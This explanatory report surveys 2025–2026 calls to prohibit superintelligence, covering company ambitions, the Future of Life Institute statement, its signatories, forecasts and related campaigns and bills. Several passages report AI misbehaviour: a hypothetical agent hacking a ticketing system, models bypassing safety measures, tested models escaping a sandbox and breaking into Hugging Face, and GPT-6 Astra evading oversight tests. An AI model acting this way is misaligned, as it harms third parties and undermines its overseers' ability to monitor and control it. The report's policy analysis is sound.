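# Calls to Prohibit Superintelligence Until There Is Scientific Consensus on Safety and Public Support

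## What superintelligence means and which companies said they would build it

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing it. The ban would stay in force until scientists broadly agree that developers can build such a system safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. During 2025 several large technology companies declared that they meant to build superintelligence.

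### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train these models rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs fit a vast body of examples or earn high scores on set tasks. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, and people often use it as a rough guide to how capable the model will be.

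Training compute is a rough stand-in for capability because methods improve. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that a dollar buys about 1.5 times more computing each year and that spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times a year. Together these explain why the largest training runs have grown roughly fourfold a year for a decade. Better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. Multiplying the three factors (1.5 × 2.5 × 3) gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". They warn that each factor is uncertain and that the true rate could be a good deal higher or lower. A fixed amount of training compute still yields more capability every year.

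Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that roughly matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that surpasses that level. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), who heads Microsoft's AI division, writes that AGI matches human performance at all tasks and superintelligence goes "far beyond that performance". Superintelligence must be superhuman across a broad range of tasks, so AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, does not count. Both terms have competing definitions, some far more demanding than others. Genewein and colleagues, for example, reserve "superintelligence" for systems that outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts.

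Recursive self-improvement is AI designing better AI, which then designs still better AI. Much of the disagreement about superintelligence is about how strong this loop would be. Under ordinary exponential growth, a quantity doubles at a fixed interval. Genewein and colleagues point out that if AI speeds up AI research, growth could instead become hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises with the quantity. In the simplest case, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so if the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. No physical process can continue like that, and in practice some bottleneck slows growth, producing an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows at what point AI research would slow down in this way.

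Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers or users intend. Controllability is people's ability to direct, correct and shut down the system. A controllable system might still carry out an instruction in a way its user would hate, and a well-aligned one might be impossible to switch off. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates misalignment with an AI system that is asked to book cinema tickets and gets them in a way the user never intended, by hacking into the ticketing system and taking seats that other people already hold.

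### Whether people could keep control

The worry about control is that this kind of mismatch could also be hard to notice. Training rewards results that look good to whoever checks them, and checking gets harder as the system becomes more capable than the checkers. Dragan and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which even Go experts did not recognise as strong when the program played it. They also study the possibility that a system could detect that its goals conflict with its instructions and deliberately bypass the safety measures meant to stop it. Such a system would be hard to contain because, unlike a human adversary, it could be copied exactly, memory included, run faster on better hardware and moved between computers, either by its operators or by the system itself. Suleyman adds that a system that keeps improving itself would have to be contained and aligned "constantly,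 in perpetuity", and that every laboratory and government would have to manage it. He writes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has a reassuring answer.

Others doubt that things will go this way. Genewein and colleagues cite the view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI may prove a "normal technology", with effects as large as the internet's but slow enough for societies to adapt. Each advance also tends to take more effort as a field matures, so AI's contribution might only offset the rising difficulty, and the philosopher David Thorstad regards sustained hyperbolic growth as a strong assumption. Even a very capable system would still face physical and computational limits. Some are also optimistic about safety. Dragan and colleagues expect to use AI systems to check other AI systems, for instance by having them debate, and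 the head of OpenAI, Sam Altman, has argued for releasing ever stronger systems gradually so that society can learn from each. The doubts about speed are better developed than the optimism about safety, but they mainly concern when and how suddenly superintelligence might arrive, and someone who shares them can still think that nobody knows how to control it.

### Companies that named superintelligence as a goal

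OpenAI had long described its mission in terms of AGI. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence* gives the company's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also reports a second definition, agreed with Microsoft for their contract, under which AGI was AI able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. In January 2025, Altman wrote in an essay called *Reflections* that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond it, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He did not define the term, but said superintelligent tools could speed up scientific discovery well beyond what people could manage alone. A month earlier, in remarks that Time quoted, he had predicted "a long continuation" between AGI and superintelligence, with the world going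 on much as before in the meantime.

By June 2025 Altman's tone was more urgent. In *The Gentle Singularity* he declared that "the takeoff has started" and that OpenAI was, before anything else, "a superintelligence research company". He called the use of existing AI tools in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he acknowledged that this was far from a system rewriting its own code unaided. He wrote that the industry should first solve the alignment problem, by which he meant robustly guaranteeing that AI systems act on "what we collectively really want over the long-term", and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. The first step is close to the first condition in the Future of Life Institute's statement, but Altman did not say who would decide whether the industry had solved the problem, or propose that development wait for that decision.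 In 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint on superintelligence, which it presented as the start of a public debate that could not be put off.

On 30 June 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, told staff that he was bringing the company's AI work together in an organisation called Meta Superintelligence Labs. In the memo, which Fortune (2025) obtained, he wrote that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and that he would do "what it takes for Meta to lead the way". On 30 July he published a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, in which he reported "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" and described the improvement as slow for now "but undeniable".

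In his letter, Zuckerberg did not define superintelligence, but he gave a view of who should have it. He wrote that others in the industry, whom he did not name, wanted to direct it centrally towards automating all valuable work. Meta would instead give everyone their own, to help them pursue their goals, be better friends and "grow to become the person you aspire to be". It is hard to tell from this whether he meant a system that outperforms all of humanity or a very good assistant, perhaps built into a pair of glasses. He promised that Meta would be rigorous about "novel safety concerns" and careful about which models it released openly.

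On 6 November 2025, two weeks after the call for a ban, Suleyman announced that he would lead a superintelligence team at Microsoft with the goal of building "humanist superintelligence". Elsewhere on the company's site, he defined this as advanced AI "designed to remain controllable, aligned" and in the service of people. In the longer essay, he wrote that it would "tend towards the domain specific" and have restricted autonomy. His leading example was medicine, where a Microsoft system had scored 85 per cent on the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s diagnostic case challenges. He wrote that human doctors score about 20 per cent at most. He expected systems of this kind to pose less severe containment problems.

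An AI system that excels at diagnosis but can do little else is not superintelligence in the sense of the 2025 statement, and neither is AlphaGo. Suleyman's essay can therefore be read as announcing a goal that the proposed ban would allow. But he was not entirely consistent, because he also had in mind an AI companion for everyone that would help people learn, act and be productive, which would require ability in more than one domain. He also conceded that less safe models might develop faster than his.

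Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the fourth company, Safe Superintelligence Inc., with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross in June 2024 (Constellation Research, *Safe Superintelligence Inc. launches*, 2024). On its website, the company describes "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The founders intend to make their systems more capable as quickly as they can while keeping safety ahead. The website gives no definition of superintelligence and no test for whether safety is ahead, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

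### Companies that used other words

In March 2025 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, sent recommendations to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that listed four properties of "powerful AI". It would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, use every interface open to a person doing digital work, reason through complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. In its public summary, the company said it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. In the full submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote more cautiously that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027".

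In an April 2025 article for Google DeepMind, Dragan and colleagues discussed AGI but did not mention superintelligence. They defined AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks" and thought it "could be here within the coming years". In a 2026 report from the laboratory, Genewein and colleagues analysed how AI might pass from AGI to superintelligence, whether through larger models, new methods, large collectives of AI systems or recursive self-improvement. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, signed both publications. The 2026 report is research and does not commit the company to building superintelligence.

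The companies' ambitions may differ less than their vocabulary suggests. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" to mean roughly the level of the median person, so a system that equals Nobel laureates in most fields and works for weeks without help would be well above it. Whether that system would count as superintelligence depends on how far it exceeds the laureates and in how many fields. Anthropic gave the most checkable description of what it expected, though it avoided the word "superintelligence". Meta used the word most prominently but gave no such description.

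### Where things stand in December 2026

AI systems have advanced a long way since those declarations. Genewein and colleagues list some of what AI had done by the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's models produced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. They also wrote hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs that a computer can check. AI translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. It also found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, each of which would let an ordinary user gain more control over a machine. Runs like these are expensive today, but if computing costs for a fixed task fall fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues conservatively assume,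 a job that costs a billion dollars now would cost about $250,000 in six years.

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that works directly inside other software. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) describes demonstrations in which the model formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while handling errands such as booking a tennis court. At launch it was unclear how reliably it would do such work outside demonstrations. It was the first model to reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's safety rules class as "critical", meaning it could potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

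With the same release, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessors in tests of whether it could evade oversight. The company described the decline as serious, although the model still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing, which nobody classes as superintelligent, had escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

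At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI president Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Asked to place its arrival, he said "I think it might be about this model", and he closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, took this as a claim that the model qualifies as AGI. Brockman's fuller remarks, which Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes from another report, were less definite. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term, which seems a fair description of Brockman's remark, though not of the model. Genewein and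 colleagues more usefully describe current systems as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

Forecasts have shortened too. The AI Futures Project is a small research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. For most of 2026 its members thought events were moving more slowly than the scenario predicted. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed.

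Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their forecasts in November. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the group calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 per cent.

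Everyone who wrote the update now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world if it could have only one. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. This second milestone is close to the 2025 statement's description of superintelligence.

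Lifland and colleagues reached the 2027 date by several methods. Extending the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, gives the second half of 2027. Extending the speed-up that AI company staff report in their own work gives the middle of 2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that reproduce the 1.7 figure, and a later date when the runs must also match a slower pace in May. The agreement among these results offers limited reassurance, because the evidence that most changed the group's views was one estimate, with a wide range, of progress at one company. They say they published in haste, and they could not determine why their earlier model was wrong.

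*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a survey of reactions to METR's estimate, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and that many people remain sceptical. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The heads of several AI companies have also proposed slowdowns.

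## The October 2025 statement, the campaigns around it and who signed

In October 2025, almost a year before the heads of AI companies began to propose slowdowns, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would stay in place until there was "strong public buy-in" and until most scientists agreed that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control. Both conditions are necessary, but signatories do not promise to support lifting the ban once both are met.

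In a paragraph of context above the sentence, the institute acknowledges that AI tools may bring great gains in health and prosperity, but notes that many leading AI companies aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade. It lists the fears this has raised: economic obsolescence, the loss of power, freedom, civil liberties and dignity, threats to national security and, at worst, human extinction. The institute also defines superintelligence there, using the demanding standard of "essentially all cognitive tasks".

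The institute's press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence more loosely, as a system that can beat all humans at "most cognitive tasks". The release is now dated 27 March 2026, but the institute issued it on 22 October 2025. News reports from that day, including Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), confirm the launch.

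### Why it names no law, agency or threshold

The institute says it aims to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This matters because people often speak up only when they expect others to join them. A legislator may privately think that building superintelligence now would be reckless, assume that few colleagues agree, and keep quiet. If the colleagues reason the same way, even a majority can stay silent. A public list of names shows them that others agree.

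The phrase comes from the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from 2023 that places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its organisers wanted to make it common knowledge that many experts took severe risks seriously. The Future of Life Institute used the same method to make a demand. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety presents the 2025 letter as both a record of opinion about the risks and a call for action.

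Each added detail, such as who would enforce the ban or how much training compute a company may use, gives someone a reason not to sign, so the statement names no law, agency or threshold, and nobody to judge whether its conditions hold. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, signed because he thought it was basically common sense, and said it was not a detailed policy proposal. Max Tegmark, then the institute's president, compared it with the demand to ban child labour, which people rightly made before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Mowshowitz reports both remarks in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He also signed, and takes the statement to rule out any step with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence "under anything like present conditions".

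The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that any workable version of the statement would be far less appealing to sign, and that child labour is much easier to regulate than superintelligence. A signature therefore shows that someone opposes a rush to superintelligence, but not that they would accept the inspections or international body that a ban might need.

Signatories also disagree about what the ban should lead to. In the quotations that Hardin collected for the launch, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, spoke of what people must work out to "safely advance toward superintelligence". The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called creating such machines immoral and "completely unnecessary". Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, said the proposal was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. People who would accept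 superintelligence later can sign alongside people who would never accept it, because neither group wants anyone to build it now.

### Who signed

Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's models, are the best-known AI scientists on the list. Another signatory is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, who has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The press release lists five Nobel laureates: Hinton, the physicists Frank Wilczek and John C. Mather, the economist Daron Acemoğlu, and Beatrice Fihn, who led the anti-nuclear campaign that received the 2017 peace prize. Around the end of October, the Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* counted eight.

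The former security officials include Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed alongside Rice and Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman. Seven former members of Congress from both parties signed, as did Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland.

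The religious signatories include Moore, his fellow evangelical Walter Kim and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. The most famous business figures are Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Virgin founder Richard Branson. The artists include Stephen Fry, Kate Bush, Grimes, will.i.am and Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Prince Harry and his wife Meghan also signed, and Bloomberg Law and Fortune both put his name first in their headlines. Fortune covered the launch in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI* (Nolan, 2025).

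The Center for AI Safety describes the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. A singer's signature has some bearing on the condition of public support, since a ban that depends on such support needs supporters outside computer science. It is not evidence about whether engineers can control a superintelligence.

Neither the institute nor the press named the head of any leading American AI company among the signatories. Mowshowitz recalls that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about extinction in 2023. They could sign that statement without changing their plans, but the 2025 statement called for prohibiting what Altman, at least, had openly said OpenAI was working towards. AI researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did sign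 the 2025 statement, according to the institute's newsletter.

The newsletter also lists two AI company executives: Emad Mostaque, who founded the image-generation company Stability AI, and Peng Zhang, whose company it does not name. The chief executive of Z.ai, a Chinese developer of large models, has the same name. If he is the signatory, he is an exception among the heads of frontier companies, nearly all of whom did not sign.

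### How many signed

The statement appeared with more than 800 names, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). By that evening the Future of Life Institute was advertising more than 15,000. Within days Mowshowitz found 32,214, already more than the 31,810 that the institute's *FLI Open Letters* shows for its 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. The institute's newsletter gave almost 65,000 at about the end of October, while the Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 by November.

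The figures for 2026 conflict. A copy of the statement's website stored on 26 July 2026 shows 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, but in June the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters showed 134,015. The July copy probably preserves an old number, because signature counts do not normally fall by tens of thousands and 71,390 is only about 6,000 more than the institute had ten days after the launch. That would make 134,015 the latest count. Alternatively, the two totals may come from different stages of checking, because the institute verifies email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and reviews entries before it publishes them.

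### The Global Call for AI Red Lines and its deadline

A month before the statement, on 22 September 2025, the French Center for AI Safety and another non-profit, The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits for AI, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". A red line is a specific prohibition on a use of AI, such as letting it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, or on a behaviour, such as a system copying itself without permission. The organisers give examples but do not endorse a particular list, and would leave that choice to scientists and diplomats.

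Superintelligence is not among the examples. The closest one would forbid systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". That would block an escaped system from upgrading itself, but it would not obviously stop a company from authorising its AI to design a better successor, which is the form of recursive self-improvement that companies are pursuing.

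Senior people from AI companies signed the narrower request, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, Anthropic's chief information security officer Jason Clinton and Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind. Z.ai signed as an organisation. More than 300 people and 90 organisations have now signed, and 15 of the people hold a Nobel Prize or a Turing Award.

As of early December 2026, no such agreement exists, and governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September, is the closest they have come. In it, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Within days, the organisers of the Red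 Lines campaign counted more than 27 heads of state and government supporting it.

The United States was unwilling to take that approach. The Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. The United States did make a deal with China on AI incidents, but the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls it narrow.

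On 9 November, governments, researchers and companies meeting in Paris pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, *Finland's AI Safety Push*, 2026). In the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), the participants describe a common responsibility in building advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", which falls well short of a prohibition. On 24 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). His target date is almost a year after the campaign's.

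The organisers had also suggested a more modest step for the end of 2026, a statement by willing governments that would open negotiations on a treaty. In September 2026 they were still asking for those negotiations to begin. In CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), they also urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". This resembles the Future of Life Institute's first condition, applied to a precursor to superintelligence, and the institute signed the 2026 statement.

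### Calls for a plain ban

Also in September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established alignment research group, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training shapes a system's behavior but doesn't let developers choose its goals. They conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would pursue its own goals and everyone would die, whichever company or country built it. They call for an international treaty to stop development everywhere. Soares still signed the 2025 statement. According to Mowshowitz, he would have written a different one but did not want to quarrel over small differences.

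Other researchers found such differences harder to set aside. At about the same time, a small group of organisers asked people who had worked on alignment, mostly outside the frontier companies, to sign a short statement backing a global ban or pause on superintelligence. Some agreed with the view but would not sign because they disliked an ambiguous term, wanted a sentence closer to their own thinking, or wanted the statement to mention a danger they cared about. Several felt that their expertise covered technical facts but not policy. Some also argued that the field had limited political influence and should save it until a catastrophe made politicians listen.

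Another objection was that the ban looked permanent because the statement included no mechanism for lifting it. The organisers replied that no ban is permanent, and that they had in mind one about as hard to reverse as the bans on human cloning and ozone-depleting chemicals. They argued that any ban can already be lifted if scientists agree that it should end and enough of the public supports them. The Future of Life Institute's two conditions made this default explicit. The organisers conceded that a ban could remain in place after the reasons for it had gone, and gave nuclear power as an example of a technology that regulators may have held back for too long.

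They also accepted that people have a good reason not to sign if the sentence misstates their views. They suggested that those who feared standing alone promise to sign once a certain number of colleagues had signed, which addresses the common-knowledge problem.

The refusals show that a list of names can understate how many experts agree. Readers also cannot tell what share of experts agree unless the organisers publish how many people they asked. The Future of Life Institute seems to have avoided some of these problems by showing its text privately to prominent people before the launch. Its list of open letters dates the statement to 22 September 2025, a month before it became public.

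### ControlAI and British lawmakers

In December 2024 ControlAI, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI, began writing to British parliamentarians with whom it had no previous connection. A year later more than 100 had signed its statement (Friedman, 2025, *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*). *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* gives the total on 5 May 2026 as 125, with 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. The supporters listed beside ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary.

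In their statement, these lawmakers recall the warnings about extinction, praise specialised AI for its benefits to science and medicine, and declare that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They ask the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". They do not call for a ban, so a member of parliament could support their request and still oppose prohibition.

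Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, told Friedman that countries should prohibit superintelligence, restrict its precursors and negotiate an agreement to halt development everywhere. In a version of its *Campaign Statement* for Germany, ControlAI asks signatories to support an international prohibition under a "trust but verify" regime. The text seems to be adapted from a Canadian one, because it still names Canada as the country negotiating. It lists one supporter, Matthias David Mieves.

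Reporters have sometimes confused these overlapping campaigns. Friedman's article originally named Hinton and Bengio as backers of ControlAI's campaign, but it was corrected to say that they had signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. That statement is a warning about extinction and does not propose a particular remedy.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration and the institute's later demands

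The two conditions appeared again in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which a coalition of American organisations drew up in workshops and ratified in New Orleans. The declaration contains 33 principles under five themes, from keeping humans in charge to holding companies accountable. One principle would bar the development of superintelligence until there is both scientific consensus on safety and control and strong public support.

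Many of the individual endorsers had signed the October statement, including Bannon, Beck, Rice, Moore, Kim, Bengio and Russell. The institute's press release, Hardin (2026), *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, also lists organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO trade union federation and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Such groups have members, staff and lobbying experience, which a list of individual names lacks.

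On the other hand, the prohibition is only one of the declaration's 33 items. The press release highlights the refusal of legal personhood for AI, labels that tell people when they are dealing with a bot, and criminal liability for executives, but does not mention the ban on superintelligence. A teachers' union that joined because of chatbots' effects on children may accept the ban without much thought, so its endorsement of the declaration is weaker evidence of support for a ban than a signature on the October statement.

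By September 2026 the Future of Life Institute was making more specific demands of its own. After that month's debates at the United Nations, its president, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, urged every country to license AI companies and require them to guarantee a system's safety and controllability before developing it and again before releasing it. He also wanted companies to be liable, executives to be criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, and companies that fail basic safety requirements to be excluded from national markets. He called for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, particularly recursive self-improvement. Under such licensing, each company would have to meet the first condition of the 2025 statement, probably as judged by a regulator rather than the scientific community. Aguirre did not ask for anything corresponding to the statement's other condition,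 public buy-in.

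## How a conditional prohibition differs from a pause

Under the rule in the 2025 statement, nobody may develop superintelligence until there is both strong public support for it and scientific consensus on its safety and control. The ban stays if only one condition is met, for example if scientists agree but the public objects.

An ordinary pause ends on a set date, and developers may then resume work regardless of what anyone has learned. The difference from a conditional prohibition matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose that after six months experts are evenly split on whether a new method keeps AI under control. A six-month pause would expire, and people who wanted more time would have to argue for an extension. A conditional prohibition would stay in force because half of the experts is not a broad consensus, so people who wanted to build would have to persuade the rest.

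The two also differ in scope. A pause stops work on AI above some level that companies have already reached or soon will, whether or not the result would be superintelligent. The 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, which does not exist yet, so in principle the prohibition could become law without immediately stopping anyone's work.

### The two statements of 2023

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. Signatories included Bengio, Russell, Wozniak and Elon Musk. The institute suggested training compute as a rough measure of which systems were too powerful. The letter also called for independent audits before training, tracking of large pools of computing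 power and public money for safety research.

Altman complained that the letter missed "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". Yudkowsky objected that it did not go far enough. He thought alignment might take decades to solve and wanted a pause with no end date. Fixed terms do have a real weakness here, since nobody had reason to think the problem would take six months. The pause never happened, and the companies went on to invest heavily in larger models.

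The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk followed the pause letter in May 2023. It proposed no restrictions, so it didn't need to specify when any would begin or end. Mowshowitz places the 2025 statement between these two because it demands more than a shift of priorities but does not ask anyone to stop building ordinary AI.

He declined to sign the pause letter but was glad at the time that it existed, which he now calls a mistake. In his view, the letter weakened the extinction statement, and opponents have used it for years to mock anyone who warns about future AI, as if all of them had wanted a pause in 2023. This probably helps explain why supporters of the 2025 statement were so keen to say that they were not asking for a pause.

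### Permanent bans and the wording Marcus prefers

Unlike a conditional prohibition, a permanent ban does not end when certain conditions are met. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and separately pause advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

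The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry who signed the 2023 pause letter, publicly opposed the bill the same day. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that the world may need a temporary pause, perhaps for years, and he has called for an AI agency since 2023. But he considers a "permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI" too broad and sure to leave the United States behind. He also thinks the sponsors are naive about how hard it is to measure AI against people and neglect the harm AI does now.

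Some of this would also apply to a conditional ban. If only the United States stopped, it could fall behind whether or not its law set conditions for lifting the ban. Marcus's complaint about permanence applies more specifically to the bill. Under the bill, a company with good evidence of safety would need Congress to change the law, whereas under a conditional ban it could take the evidence to whoever judges the conditions. The prospect of permission gives companies a reason to do the safety research, but also a reason to press for early approval, and a regulator may be easier to pressure than a majority in both chambers.

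Marcus suggests that the sponsors borrow wording from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. It would let developers keep building narrow tools, as well as systems "significantly below the current frontier" in software development, hacking and autonomy. They could build systems with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only once they had shown "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that alignment, control and oversight were sufficient. Marcus likes this because it sets a high bar and leaves companies an incentive to meet it.

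Aguirre's wording is easier to satisfy than the 2025 statement in one respect, because it requires convincing an authority but not the public, but its scope is much wider. A company would need approval to train its next general-purpose model even if everyone agreed that the model would fall short of superintelligence. Marcus objected to the breadth of the bill, yet the wording he prefers would restrict much of what frontier companies are doing now.

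Dean Ball has nearly the opposite preference. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Ball said he would have kept silent if the 2025 statement had simply called for never building superintelligence. The idea of "until proven safe" worried him because he could not see how existing research would proceed under it. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed the conditions were a concession to people like Ball. A possible explanation is that a safety test needs an official to decide which research may go on, while "never" can remain a moral declaration. Mowshowitz doubts that Ball would have kept silent. He also thinks nobody can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and that the realistic aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

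### Slowdowns and capability limits in 2026

In 2026, people inside the AI companies began asking for ways to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Its model Claude was already writing more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code, and Anthropic warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

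On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that a day later it had more than 1,200 signatories, including senior executives. They wanted the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in one country, or everywhere, build AI above a given level of capability.

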